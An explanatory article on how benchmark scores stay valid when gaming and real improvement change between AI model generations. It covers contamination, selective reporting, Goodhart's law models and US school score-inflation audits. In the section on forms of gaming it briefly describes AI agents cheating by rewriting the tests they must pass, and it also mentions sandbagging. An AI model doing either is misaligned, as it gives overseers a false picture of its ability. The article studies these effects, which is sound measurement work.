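# How benchmark validity holds up when gaming and genuine improvement change across AI model generations

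## What does a benchmark score measure, and what counts as gaming it?

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare models. The tasks may be labeling photographs, answering exam questions or repairing faulty programs, and the score is usually the percentage that a model gets right. Companies advertise new models with these scores. Regulators have begun to rely on benchmarks too. The European Union's AI Act lists them among the tools for deciding whether a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. People also often cite the trend in scores across model generations as evidence of how fast AI is advancing.

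A benchmark score can rise from one model generation to the next because the newer model is more capable, or because something raised the score without improving the model's ability, such as test questions appearing in its training data. Both can happen at once. If the contribution of each changes between generations, the trend in scores can change even when ability keeps improving at the same rate.

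### From a score to a conclusion

Benchmarking in its present form dates from the late 1980s. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, had funded years of grand promises about machine intelligence and wanted to know whether anyone was making progress. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) describes the method DARPA adopted, which was to pose a narrow problem, publish data for building models, and score every model on further data that its builders had not seen. Such a benchmark has a problem, a dataset split into training and evaluation parts, a metric and a public leaderboard. In MNIST, a famous early example, the problem is to identify handwritten digits in small gray images. Current methods get about 99.87% of them right, so researchers regard it as solved. Benchmarks for language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, often supply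 only the evaluation part. Developers choose the training data themselves, which causes much of the trouble with scores.

A score on MNIST measures a model's performance on one collection of images, but people want to know whether the model can read handwritten digits. Reading handwritten digits is the target ability, meaning the ability the benchmark stands for beyond its own items. Inferring that ability from the score requires assumptions. Freiesleben and Zezulka express this reasoning as M(F) ∧ A → I, where a measurement M of a set of models F, together with assumptions A, implies an inference I.

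Inferring an ability from a benchmark score takes several steps, each with its own assumptions. To infer how a model would do on new items of the same kind, one must assume that the model is independent of the evaluation data, that the items are a random sample from one population, and that there are enough of them. To infer how it would do on other benchmarks of the same ability, one must also assume that its performance holds up when the data, the exact problem or the metric changes. A conclusion about the ability itself needs a further argument that the tasks capture what matters in it. A failure at any step can undermine the conclusion, even if the other steps are sound.

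On this account, validity belongs to the conclusion drawn from a test, not to the test itself, so the same scores can support one conclusion but not another. ImageNet, the benchmark that dominated image-recognition research in the 2010s, is an example. When researchers tried its leading models on similar but new images, accuracy fell sharply, but the order of the models stayed largely the same. The original scores therefore supported the conclusion that one model was better than another, but not that a model recognized 95% of images.

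Researchers can't directly check whether a test measures an ability as abstract as reasoning, so they look at how its results relate to those of other tests. *Convergent validity*, as *Measuring what Matters* (2025) explains, means that a test's results agree with those of other tests for similar things, and *discriminant validity* means that they agree only with those. For example, Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, says that a model that does better than average on one mathematics benchmark should do so on another, and that the two benchmarks should agree more closely with each other than with a history quiz. Discriminant validity is hard to achieve with language models. Kearns cites a study of 591 models in which scores on different benchmarks correlated at 0.73 on average, and the main statistical factor covered every benchmark. The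 ability a benchmark is meant to measure may therefore be hard to distinguish from a general ability to do well on benchmarks.

### Four forms of gaming

Gaming is anything that raises a score without a matching rise in the target ability, whether or not anyone intended it. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) uses the word more narrowly, for strategic actions that aim to improve a particular model's place on a leaderboard. The wider definition suits questions of measurement better, because an accidental leak of test questions distorts a score as much as a deliberate one. Outsiders can also rarely tell whether a leak was deliberate, since the leading companies keep their training data secret.

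*Contamination* is the presence of a benchmark's own items or answers in a model's training data. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, by Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, recounts a 2023 test of OpenAI's GPT-4 on problems from the programming contest site Codeforces. The model regularly solved easy problems added before September 5, 2021, but none of the easy ones added later. Memorization is the obvious explanation. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, from February 2026, reports similar evidence for that benchmark, which consists of real faults in open-source software. Every frontier model the company tested could reproduce, for certain tasks, either the original human-written fix or exact details of the problem statement.

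*Training on the test task* means training on tasks like the benchmark's, but not on the benchmark's own items. For example, if a benchmark consists of multiple-choice law questions, a developer can train a model on thousands of multiple-choice questions about other subjects. The model will get better at weighing four options and naming one by its letter, but a search of the training data for the benchmark's questions would find no matches.

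*Selective submission or reporting* can raise a published score without any change to the model. Scores vary partly by chance, so a developer who tests several versions and publishes only the best result will tend to overstate that version's ability. If ten versions are equally able and their scores scatter normally around the same true value, the highest score will on average be about one and a half standard deviations above it. Kearns cites 2025 work by Singh and colleagues, who showed that selective reporting by commercial developers had distorted comparisons on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on people's votes between pairs of answers. Readers often cannot judge the size of the effect. Eriksson and colleagues describe a review of 24 language model benchmarks, of which no more than ten repeated their evaluations or reported statistical significance.

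Developers also choose where to compete. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026) treats a leaderboard as any group of models that some customers might compare, such as those under a certain size. A company then has reason to enter a weak model that cannot win overall but might top a smaller list, so the models on a leaderboard are not a neutral sample of those that exist.

*Cheating* is a model's own use of a flaw in the test, or of a forbidden shortcut, to get credit. The term applies to tests of AI agents, which are models that carry out multi-step tasks with tools such as a command line. For example, an agent asked to make a program pass its tests might rewrite the tests. Simpler models could also benefit from flaws in a test, but only by picking up patterns in their data. Eriksson and colleagues describe an X-ray classifier that detected collapsed lungs with high accuracy,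 mostly because many of the positive images showed a chest drain, the tube doctors use to treat the condition. Performance dropped by over 20% when researchers removed the images with drains. The classifier broke no rule and nobody meant to mislead, whereas an agent that edits its tests acts to get credit, so its behavior merits separate study.

### Preparation that also teaches

Preparing a model for a test often improves the skill being tested, which makes it hard to tell how much of the preparation is gaming. For example, a developer who trains a model on a million school mathematics problems before a test of school mathematics is probably teaching it both mathematics and patterns specific to that test.

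Schools faced this question long before AI developers did. In *Appropriateness of Teachers' Test-Preparation Practices* (1991), Popham proposed that test preparation should not raise students' scores unless it also raises their mastery of the material the test samples. Drilling students on the current test breaks this rule and is also cheating. Drilling them on last year's version breaks the rule too. Ordinary teaching is acceptable if the practice problems vary in form, such as subtraction in columns, in rows and as story problems, but not if they all use the test's exact format, because students are then less likely to generalize what they learn. Popham surveyed 172 teachers, administrators and school board members, and majorities in every group considered same-format practice appropriate. He had no data on what the students could do afterwards, so the disagreement rested on guesses about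 how far their learning would generalize.

Such disputes can be settled by measuring how much of a gain carries over to other measures of the target ability. That part is genuine, and the rest is gaming. The National Academies, the US scientific advisory body, describes a hypothetical test that covers three-quarters of a school subject and leaves out the rest, which is typically more demanding. Say a student knows 60% of both parts. The teacher then moves time from the untested material to the tested material, and the student ends up knowing 72% of what the test covers and 24% of what it leaves out. The score has risen by 12 points, but mastery of the whole subject is still 60% (0.75 × 72 + 0.25 × 24 = 60), so a second test that covered the whole subject would show no gain.

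This criterion makes motives irrelevant and allows a gain to be partly genuine, but it requires two judgments. The first is how broadly to define the target ability, because getting better at subtraction in columns is real progress if that is all anyone cares about. The second is whether the other measures share the original benchmark's weakness. If every mathematics benchmark used multiple-choice questions, skill at multiple choice would raise scores on all of them and be mistaken for mathematical ability.

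### The score equation

Psychologists commonly write the relation between tests and abilities as a sum. In the basic factor model, which Kearns applies to language models, x = Lf + e: the observed scores x are the hidden abilities f, weighted by how strongly each test responds to each ability (the "loadings" L), plus error e. For one benchmark and one target ability, with gaming as a term of its own, this becomes

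S = a + bC + G + e

Here S is a model's score and C is its target ability. The constant a reflects how easy the benchmark is. The sensitivity b is how much the score rises when ability rises by one unit. G is gaming, and e is noise, which averages to zero over repeated tests. If a developer publishes only the lucky results, their average boost from noise counts as G.

The sum works only on a scale without a ceiling. Percentages stop at 100, so a model at 95% has little room to gain however much it improves. Researchers usually fix this by converting percentages to log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. On that scale, the step from 50% to 73% is about as long as the step from 95% to 98%. This choice has some empirical support, as Kearns reports a finding that the matching S-shaped curve predicted benchmark scores from training compute most accurately.

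G can differ between models, and it may depend on C, since a model with a better memory can benefit more from leaked answers. G can also be negative. A student who has never seen a multiple-choice test scores below their actual knowledge, which is why Popham approved of brief lessons in test-taking. A model also scores below its ability when its developer has deliberately made it underperform, which researchers call sandbagging.

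People use benchmark scores in three ways, and the equation shows what each requires. The most demanding use requires *level validity*, which means that scores support conclusions about how able a model is. Solving for ability gives C = (S − a − G − e)/b, so one must know a and b, and G must be either near zero or well estimated.

*Ranking validity* means that scores support conclusions about which of several models is abler. The difference between two models' scores is

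S₁ − S₂ = b(C₁ − C₂) + (G₁ − G₂) + (e₁ − e₂)

Subtracting one model's score from the other's removes the constant and any gaming the two models have in common. The weaker model then ranks higher only if its advantage in gaming and luck outweighs its deficit in ability. When a benchmark combines many tasks, the ranking also depends on how they are combined. Gordienko and colleagues calculated how many of the 24 tasks in BIG-Bench Hard, a reasoning benchmark, a developer would have to include in training to bring a given model to the top of a leaderboard of 4,507. The median model needed 13 tasks if the leaderboard averaged the scores, and 22 if it ranked models by how often they beat the others.

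*Trend validity* means that scores support conclusions about how fast ability is growing. Writing Δ for the change from one generation to the next, and leaving out noise,

ΔS = bΔC + ΔG

A constant amount of gaming doesn't affect measured growth, but any change in gaming is included in it. Suppose that a is 0 and b is 1, so that a score is ability plus gaming. Two models with abilities 2 and 3 and one unit of gaming each score 3 and 4. Their successors, with abilities 3 and 4 and two units of gaming each, score 5 and 6. All four scores are too high, and the ranking within each generation is right, but scores have grown by two units while ability has grown by one. If a third generation has abilities 4 and 5 and still has two units of gaming, it scores 6 and 7. Measured growth has halved, although ability has again grown by one unit.

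Each kind of validity may hold for one generation and fail for the next. Level validity is stable if the relation between score and ability stays the same, so that the same correction works for old and new models. Ranking validity is stable if the higher-scoring model is the more capable one about as often among new models as among old ones. For trend validity to be stable, gaming must account for a constant share of each score gain. If that share is always a quarter, scores grow a third faster than ability, but a speed-up in scores still means a speed-up in ability. If the share changes, as it did between the second and third generations in the example, scores can speed up even when ability does not.

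Splitting a single score into bC and G requires a second test of the same ability, one that no model has been prepared for. If scores on that test rise by ΔT and its sensitivity is b′, then ability has risen by ΔT/b′. Gaming accounts for the rest of the benchmark gain, ΔS − (b/b′)ΔT.

The second test also has to follow the models over time. Researchers commonly validate a test by correlating its scores with another measure across many test takers at one moment. Adding the same G to every model's score does not change that correlation, so a benchmark can correlate closely with other measures in every generation and still exaggerate the improvement from one generation to the next. Koretz, McCaffrey and Hamilton (2001), in *Toward a Framework for Validating Gains Under High-Stakes Conditions*, argued that traditional validation was inadequate for score gains on school tests with serious consequences.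 Nearly two decades later, *Strengthening the tie between research and practice* (2020), from the National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME), still reported that data from a single moment cannot reveal inflated gains and that the field rarely adds methods that can.

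## When does a gamed score still tell you something?

Gaming that adds the same number of points to every model's score makes every score wrong but leaves the differences between models unchanged. A hospital using these scores would still pick the best of five models, but if it needed a model that could pass a medical exam, it might buy one that would fail.

A ranking can also stay correct when models gain different amounts from gaming, as long as ability plus gaming still rises with ability. Suppose two models have abilities of 50 and 60. If gaming adds 10% to each, they score 55 and 66, which widens the gap but keeps the order. If gaming adds 20 points to the weaker model and 12 to the stronger one, they score 70 and 72, so the order holds but the gap shrinks from 10 points to 2. If the weaker model gains 25 points instead, it scores 75 and ranks above the stronger one.

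Gaming is probably closest to equal across models when developers all collect training data from the same public websites and those websites contain the leaked questions. Even then, models differ in how much they memorize, and some developers prepare for a test harder than others. It therefore helps to know how much gaming can vary before it puts models in the wrong order.

### When gaming varies between models

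Without noise and the constant, and with ability in points of score, the score equation reduces to S = C + G, ability plus gaming. Let σ_C and σ_G be the standard deviations of ability and gaming across the models, and let r be the correlation between the two. The covariance of score and ability is then σ_C² + rσ_Cσ_G, and the variance of the score is σ_C² + σ_G² + 2rσ_Cσ_G. Dividing the covariance by the standard deviations of score and ability gives

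Corr(S, C) = (σ_C + rσ_G) / √(σ_C² + σ_G² + 2rσ_Cσ_G)

Gaming affects this formula only through how much it varies between models and whether stronger or weaker models do more of it, so the average amount has no effect.

Suppose first that gaming is uncorrelated with ability, so r is 0. If abilities spread by 10 points and gaming by 5, the correlation between score and ability is 10/√125, or 0.89. If abilities spread by only 3 points while gaming still spreads by 5, the correlation drops to 3/√34, or 0.51. Gaming has not increased, but the scores have become a much worse guide to ability. If ability and gaming both follow normal distributions, the higher-scoring of two randomly chosen models is the more capable one 85% of the time in the first case and 67% in the second.

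Models differ less in ability when a comparison leaves out the weak ones. A benchmark may rank all the models on the market well, from the smallest to the largest, and still rank the top five badly. A high correlation across hundreds of models is therefore weak evidence about the order at the top, which is what most leaderboard readers care about.

Whether gaming and ability are positively or negatively correlated can matter a lot. The table shows three groups of models, each with a spread of 10 points in both ability and gaming. The last column gives the average difference in score between models whose abilities differ by 10 points.

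| Correlation of gaming with ability | Correlation of score with ability | Higher scorer is abler | Score gap for 10 points of ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.8 | 0.95 | 90% | 18 |
| 0 | 0.71 | 75% | 10 |
| −0.8 | 0.32 | 60% | 2 |

In the top row, the stronger models also game more, which almost doubles the gaps between scores but leaves the ranking nearly right. These scores have good ranking validity but poor level validity. In the bottom row, the weaker models game more, which closes most of the gap between their scores and those of the stronger models.

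The bottom row depends on gaming varying as much as ability does. If gaming has a spread of 5 points and ability a spread of 10, the correlation between score and ability cannot fall below 0.87, however gaming and ability are related. If gaming has a spread of 20 and its correlation with ability is −0.8, the correlation between score and ability is −0.45, so more able models tend to score lower.

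Gaming and genuine quality can be positively or negatively related, depending on the setting. In *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, Frankel and Kartik (2019) expect a positive relation in college admission tests, because richer families can provide both good schooling and help with the test. They find a negative relation plausible among online sellers, since a seller who pays for fake reviews may also cut corners on the product. AI developers could fit either pattern. A rich company can afford both research and test-specific training data, but a company with a weak model has more need of the test-specific data.

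### Goodhart's law

A correlation describes a whole group of models, but people mostly use leaderboards to pick from the top. Picking by score creates its own problem, which economists and computer scientists call Goodhart's law. Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy in 1975, observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone uses it for control. The better-known version comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

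*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms that the law covers. Two can occur through selection alone, as when a customer buys the model with the highest score. The third arises when someone intervenes to raise the score, and the fourth when other people, with goals of their own, respond to how the score will be used.

*Regressional* Goodhart occurs when selecting for high scores selects for luck along with merit. A high score is likely to reflect both high ability and a large boost from gaming and noise. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing a basketball team by height alone. Tall people tend to play better, but the tallest candidates will not be the best players. Manheim and Garrabrant call this form unavoidable because no usable measure is exact.

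Scores are easiest to correct when ability and the discrepancy between score and ability are independent and normally distributed. A model's expected distance from the average ability is then its distance from the average score multiplied by σ_C²/(σ_C² + σ_D²), where σ_C and σ_D are the standard deviations of ability and discrepancy. If σ_C is 10 and σ_D is 5, the factor is 0.8, so a model that scores 20 points above average is probably about 16 points better than average. If σ_C is 3 and σ_D is 5, the factor is only 0.26. The correction shrinks every score toward the average by the same proportion, so it doesn't change the ranking, and the top scorer still has the highest expected ability.

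That holds only if each model gets one chance at a lucky score. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* addresses the concern that companies can get extra chances by entering many variants of essentially the same model on leaderboards based on people's votes. If one company enters ten variants and a rival enters one model, and all eleven are equally able, each is equally likely to come first, so the first company has a ten in eleven chance of taking first place.

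*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when selection reaches scores so unusual that the old relation between score and ability no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was designed for. A benchmark can break similarly if, say, 3% of its answer key is wrong. A rise from 80% to 90% still indicates a better model. But a model that knows every right answer scores 97%, so one that scores 99% must be reproducing some of the errors, perhaps because it has memorized the key. *Embedded Agency* compares the regressional form to interpolation and the extremal form to extrapolation. The extremal break is harder to anticipate because scores in the ordinary range show no sign of it.

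*Causal* Goodhart comes from intervening to change the score rather than selecting by it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), which studies models trained to predict how people would rate an answer, gives answer length as an example. Informative answers tend to be both long and good, so a rating model may learn to favor length. Pushing for longer answers then raises the predicted rating without improving the answers. Manheim and Garrabrant describe a teacher who trains general test-taking skills in students who take two tests. Those skills were part of why the same students did well on both, so the training makes the two sets of scores less closely related. This complicates judging benchmarks by how well they agree, because preparation can reduce agreement even if neither test has changed.

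In *adversarial* Goodhart, people respond to the measure for their own ends. The stock example is a bounty on dead cobras that the British supposedly offered in colonial India, which led people to breed cobras. The psychologist Donald Campbell described the general pattern, in which a social indicator attracts more corruption the more it counts in decisions. Developers who train on leaked questions fit this pattern well. In 2022, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* described the models in its experiments as too weak to manipulate a measure themselves, and warned that its results might not hold once models could, as AI agents that cheat on tests now can.

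These mechanisms can act together. A company may train a model for a benchmark, test twenty versions and publish the luckiest score. Customers may then choose the top scorer from fifty such companies.

### How large the largest errors are

The harm from selection depends heavily on how often very large discrepancies occur. Height has a *thin tail*, since some adults are 20% taller than average but none is ten times as tall. Wealth has a *heavy tail*, and one very rich person can own more than everyone else in a town. Gaming would have a thin tail if all developers put moderate but varying effort into preparing for a test, and a heavy tail if most barely prepared and a few trained on the answers.

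El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, write a measure as the true goal plus a discrepancy, which for a benchmark means S = C + D. They assume at first that C and D are independent. Then they keep only the top fraction α of candidates and calculate the correlation between score and goal within that group as α shrinks toward zero. They call Goodhart's law *weak* if the correlation goes to zero, so that further selection is useless, and *strong* if it turns negative.

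When ability and the discrepancy are both normally distributed, the correlation between score and ability falls toward zero as selection gets stricter, but very slowly. With standard deviations of 10 for ability and 5 for the discrepancy, the correlation is 0.89 among all models, 0.64 among the top tenth by score, 0.53 among the top hundredth, and still about a third among the top one in a million. Part of this decline occurs only because the group narrows, as with the leading models above. The average ability of the selected models keeps rising throughout, because a very high score is more likely to come from two fairly large normal values than from one enormous value. With these standard deviations, when a model scores far above average, most likely about four-fifths of the excess comes from ability and one-fifth from the discrepancy.

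If ability has a ceiling and the discrepancy follows an exponential distribution, which has a somewhat heavier tail, raising the cutoff score past that ceiling does not change the average ability of the selected models. Suppose ability is uniformly distributed from 0 to 1 and the cutoff is above 1, so no model can reach it on ability alone. The exponential distribution is memoryless, meaning that the amount by which a discrepancy exceeds a required minimum has the same distribution whatever the minimum is. Models that pass therefore exceed the cutoff by the same amount on average, however able they are, and their scores carry no information about which is better. Abler models still pass more often because they need a smaller discrepancy, so the selected models are more able on average than the full group. If the discrepancy averages 0.1, the selected models have an average ability of 0.90.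 If it averages 1, their average ability is only 0.58, compared with 0.50 for models picked at random.

Under a power law, the tail is heavier still and the correlation turns negative. Suppose the density of the discrepancy falls with the fourth power of its size, and a buyer looks only at models that score above 2. A model with ability 0.9 needs a discrepancy of at least 1.1, while a model with ability 0.1 needs at least 1.9. Discrepancies above a given minimum average one and a half times that minimum. If the stronger model scores above 2, its average score is therefore 2.55 (0.9 + 1.65), compared with 2.95 (0.1 + 2.85) for the weaker one. Among the models the buyer sees, higher scores tend to belong to weaker models.

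Raising the cutoff further makes ability almost irrelevant. With a cutoff of 2, a model of ability 1 is eight times as likely to pass as a model of ability 0. With a cutoff of 100, it is only 3% more likely to pass, because both need an enormous discrepancy. The selected models are then close to a random sample, and their average ability falls back nearly to the average for all models.

The result depends on how heavy the discrepancy's tail is relative to the goal's. El-Mhamdi and Hoang also let the goal follow a power law, as it might if a few models were vastly better than the rest. If the goal has the heavier tail, the correlation among top scorers approaches 1 and selection works very well. If the discrepancy has a much heavier tail, the correlation becomes negative, though sometimes only when selection is very strict. In one of their examples, this happened only at a selection of about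 one in four million.

There is a rough limit for the dangerous cases. If a measure's correlation with the goal is ρ, keeping a smaller fraction of candidates than √(1/ρ² − 1) may be harmful. That fraction is about half at a correlation of 0.9 and 14% at 0.99. Safely selecting the top 1% requires a correlation of 0.99995. The limit is far too strict for thin tails, but few people know whether theirs are thin.

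These theorems describe infinitely many candidates and unbounded errors. A leaderboard has at most thousands of models, and no percentage score can be wrong by more than 100 points. But a small share of large errors can cause much the same problem within those limits. For example, 1,000 models might have true abilities spread evenly from 40% to 80%. Of these, 990 get scores that match their ability, and ten, chosen at random, have memorized the test and score between 95% and 100%. Score and ability correlate at 0.95 across the whole group, which would satisfy most researchers. Yet the top ten models are all memorizers, and their average ability is 60%, the same as the whole group's. The eleventh-ranked model has an ability close to 80%.

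El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a recommendation algorithm with one adjustable setting. The simulated user's tastes drifted toward whatever the algorithm recommended, and the measure of satisfaction underestimated this drift. Across the settings tried, measured and true satisfaction correlated at 0.8. The setting with the best measured result, out of 100,000, had a measured satisfaction of 61,099 but a true satisfaction of 986. The best available setting would have achieved a true satisfaction of 56,539. They chose the error themselves and say that the example is not compelling evidence about real systems, but it shows that a single wrong assumption can create a heavy tail without anyone gaming the measure.

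Independence is the other doubtful assumption, since gaming may well depend on ability. El-Mhamdi and Hoang proved that without it, the expected goal can fall without limit as selection tightens. In their construction, the discrepancy has an average of zero and the same variance at every level of the goal, but a heavier tail where the goal is low, so very high scores come mostly from terrible candidates.

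Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, studied dependence in more detail and changed the definitions to focus on what selection does to the goal:

- *No Goodhart*: the score stays positively correlated with the goal among the selected candidates, and the goal approaches its maximum.
- *Benign*: the correlation goes to zero, but the goal still approaches its maximum.
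- *Weak*: the expected goal stays below some level short of its maximum.
- *Strong*: the goal falls to its minimum.

The normal case is benign under these definitions. The power-law case with a ceiling on ability is reclassified from strong to weak, because the selected models end up average, not terrible.

Majka and El-Mhamdi found that, for normal distributions, the result holds even when goal and discrepancy are dependent. If their variances are A and B and their covariance is K, the expected goal among models scoring above a high cutoff m is about m(A + K)/(A + B + 2K). Among those models, the correlation between goal and score goes to zero as the cutoff rises, whatever the covariance. With standard deviations of 10 for the goal and 5 for the discrepancy, the multiplier of m is 0.68 if the two correlate at +0.8, 0.8 if they are independent and 1.33 if they correlate at −0.8. The negative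 correlation raises the expected ability of the selected models here because the discrepancy tends to lower able models' scores, so a model that still scores high must be very able.

The result assumes that the goal varies more than the discrepancy, which guarantees that A + K is positive. Without that assumption, raising the cutoff can select worse models even when the tails are thin. This happens, for example, with an ability spread of 10, a gaming spread of 20 and a correlation of −0.8, which give a multiplier of −0.33.

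Their second case is a strong one, in which the goal is exponentially distributed with a minimum of zero, and large discrepancies occur mostly where the goal is close to zero. Among candidates scoring above a cutoff m, the expected goal then shrinks in proportion to 1/m^(s−1), where s describes the discrepancy's tail and a larger s means a thinner tail. Doubling the cutoff divides the expected goal by 4 if s is 3, and by 16 if s is 5. Unlike in the independent case, a thinner tail makes matters worse here, because only candidates with extremely low goals can then produce the large discrepancies needed to pass. The two researchers built this dependence by hand, and nothing suggests that benchmarks share it. But it means that to judge whether picking the top scorer is safe, one has to know which models have the large errors as well as the shape of the tail.

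### When more depends on the score

So far we have treated the spread of gaming as fixed, but people game more when they have more to gain. Frankel and Kartik (2019) model this in *Muddled Information*. Each person in their model has a *natural action*, which for a test is the score they would get if nothing depended on the result, and a *gaming ability*, which is how easily they can raise the score above that level. Observers see only the final score, which mixes the two.

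*Improving Information from Manipulable Data* states a simple version. Say an observer rewards each point of score with β units of something the person wants. Raising the score by g points costs g²/(2mγ), where γ is the person's gaming ability and m is how easy the test is to manipulate. Each further point costs more than the last, so the person stops where the cost of one more point, g/(mγ), equals the reward β. The boost is therefore mβγ, and the score is

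x = η + mβγ

where η is the natural action. This is the sum of ability and gaming again, except that the spread of gaming is now mβ times the spread of gaming ability, so it grows with the stakes.

The correlation formula shows that higher stakes can turn an unchanged test into one that mainly measures gaming. If natural scores spread by 10 points and independent gaming spreads by 5, the score correlates with natural quality at 0.89 and with gaming ability at 0.45. Doubling the reward doubles the spread of gaming, and both correlations become 0.71. Doubling it again lowers the correlation with natural quality to 0.45 and raises the correlation with gaming ability to 0.89.

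If everyone has the same gaming ability, raising the stakes shifts all scores equally and the ranking stays perfect. If gaming ability varies but correlates with natural quality, higher stakes lower the correlation between score and quality toward the correlation between gaming ability and quality. When gaming ability and quality correlate at +0.8, the correlation between score and quality never falls below 0.8. When they are negatively correlated, high enough stakes make those with higher quality tend to score lower.

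*Muddled Information* also finds that when more observers see a score and reward it, people have more reason to game it, and the score becomes less informative for those who were already using it. A benchmark first used by researchers can become less informative to them when investors and customers start to watch it, even though the tasks haven't changed.

An observer can reduce the problem by committing in advance to give the score less weight. Frankel and Kartik work through a case in which the two traits are independent and have a spread of 1, and m is also 1. An observer who keeps adjusting to the data people produce ends up giving the score a weight of 0.68, while the best weight to commit to in advance is 0.59. At 0.59, people game less, and the correlation between score and quality rises from 0.83 to 0.86. The commitment is hard to keep because, once the scores are in, the observer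 would do better to give them more weight. It also requires enough influence to affect how much people game. A single bank that ignored part of a credit score would only lose business to its competitors, and a single buyer of AI models is in a similar position.

Making the test harder to manipulate lowers m, but people may respond by trusting the score more. Gans and Kominers (2026), in *Paying for Quality vs. Paying for Rank*, show that this can backfire where scores set prices, such as wages or credit terms. If gaming accounts for most of the variation in a metric, a partial repair raises trust faster than it reduces the opportunities for gaming, so people game more. Where rank decides who gets a fixed number of places, they find that repairs always reduce average gaming. First place on a leaderboard is awarded by rank, but if a company's valuation rises with every point, its score also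 sets a price.

All of this assumes that the observer wants to know people's natural quality and that gaming ability is worthless. Frankel and Kartik acknowledge that the conclusions can change if gaming ability has value, and a study of a Brazilian exam suggests that it sometimes does. Reyes, Riehl and Xu (2024), in *Stakes and Signals*, studied the ENEM, a national exam that many students took because the government used it to measure high school quality. Between 2009 and 2017, federal universities in different states switched to it for admissions at different times. Similar students thus took the same exam with little at stake in some states and years, and with a place at an elite university at stake in others.

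Higher stakes widened the score gap between private and public school students by about 10%, mostly because private school students, who have better access to test preparation, scored higher. Yet the correlations between exam scores and students' later persistence and graduation in college rose by roughly 10–30%, although under the muddled-information model we would expect the exam to become less informative. The correlations also rose among students in the same college programs, so the increase did not come merely from high scorers getting into better programs.

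Reyes and colleagues looked at individual exam questions to find out why. Private school students had improved across a wide range of skills that high schools and colleges teach, and the skills that improved more also tended to predict college results better. Much of what the model would count as gaming was therefore learning, or a sign of the diligence that helps in college. This is consistent with the theory, which concerns what a student would score without stakes, whereas a university wants to know how the student will do later. The higher correlation also doesn't show that the score levels were accurate, since private school students could have gained more points than their learning justified while the exam became better at predicting who would graduate.

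## What happened to school test scores under pressure?

Correlations like those in the Brazilian study cannot show whether a rise in average scores reflects more learning. To check such rises, researchers in the United States have used *audit tests*, second tests of the same ability that nobody has prepared for. They use *score inflation* to mean the part of a gain that does not appear on the audit test.

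In the 1980s many American states and school districts began using tests to hold teachers and schools accountable, not only to monitor students. Scores often rose within a few years. By 1988 almost every state described itself as above the national average, according to a critic named Cannell.

### Giving a district its old test again

Koretz, Linn and colleagues (1991), in *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement*, studied third graders in a large, poor, unnamed urban district. The district used a commercial multiple-choice test (Test C) until spring 1986, then switched to a similar one (Test B). In 1990 the researchers gave Test C again, to 840 students in 36 schools.

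Both tests report grade equivalents. A score of 3.7 is the national median for third graders in spring, and each tenth of a point stands for a month of schooling. The table shows the mathematics score of the median school.

| | 1986 | 1987 | 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test C | 4.25 | not used | 3.83 |
| Test B | not used | 3.7 | 4.3 |

Mathematics scores on Test B rose by six months in three years, but on Test C the students of 1990 were four months behind those of 1986. Both results make sense if the students' mathematical skills changed little while their teachers switched from preparing them for Test C to preparing them for Test B.

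The two tests also had different norms, the national samples that define an average score. Test C's norms were seven years older and easier to beat. Against newer norms, the 1990 median on Test C fell to 3.7, six months below Test B. The gap varied widely between schools. Five of the 36 schools scored at least a year lower on Test C, and one scored more than three years lower, so Test B scores were misleading about both the average and which schools were better.

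The reading results were less clear-cut. The median dropped by eight months when Test B was introduced and had recovered only one month by 1990. Test C again showed a four-month fall since 1986, but in 1990 the median school scored about the same on both tests.

Students may not try hard on a test that doesn't count. To check this, the researchers gave about 135 students a parallel form of Test B, with different questions of the same kinds, a few weeks after the official test. The two sets of results agreed to within a month, or two percentile points, so lack of effort probably doesn't explain the low scores on Test C. The students also don't seem to have learned only the official questions, although the extra practice could have hidden a small loss from either cause.

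The parallel form had new questions that nobody in the district had prepared for, yet it revealed no score inflation, while a different test of the same subject revealed half a year of it. In AI benchmark terms, a parallel form can expose contamination, but exposing training on the test task requires a test that differs in more than its questions.

*Source of Lake Wobegon*, a critique of this research, objects that the case against high stakes relies heavily on one experiment in an unidentified district with unidentified tests. It blames inflated scores on lax test security instead. The objection about anonymity is fair, since outsiders cannot check the district's circumstances. But the researchers had to promise anonymity to get access, and even so, one of the main sites withdrew weeks before testing because of the political risk. Lax security is a poor explanation for this district's scores,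 because students who had seen leaked questions should have done worse on the parallel form.

### State tests and the national test

Later studies used an existing test as the audit, the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which the federal government gives to samples of students. Each student answers only some of the questions, and no student or school receives a score, so teachers have little reason to prepare students for it.

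Texas students had to pass the state's own test, the TAAS, to graduate, and the scores affected how teachers and principals were evaluated. Scores rose so fast that people spoke of a "Texas miracle." In *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?*, Klein, Hamilton and colleagues (2000) compared gains on the TAAS with gains on NAEP. From 1994 to 1998, fourth-grade reading scores rose by 0.31 to 0.49 standard deviations on the TAAS, depending on the racial or ethnic group. On NAEP they rose by 0.13 for white students and 0.15 for students of color, about as much as in the country as a whole. If a standard deviation means the same on both tests, only about 30–40% of the TAAS gain carried over to NAEP.

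Some of the improvement was real. Texas fourth graders gained 0.25 to 0.43 standard deviations in mathematics on NAEP between 1992 and 1996, well above the national gain, although TAAS gains over a similar period were much larger. The gap between white and black students was shrinking on the TAAS but growing slightly on NAEP, and by 1998 it was about half as large on the TAAS as on NAEP. Heavier test preparation in schools with many poor and minority students could explain this difference. A ceiling effect could also explain it, since some students answered nearly every TAAS question correctly and had little room to improve.

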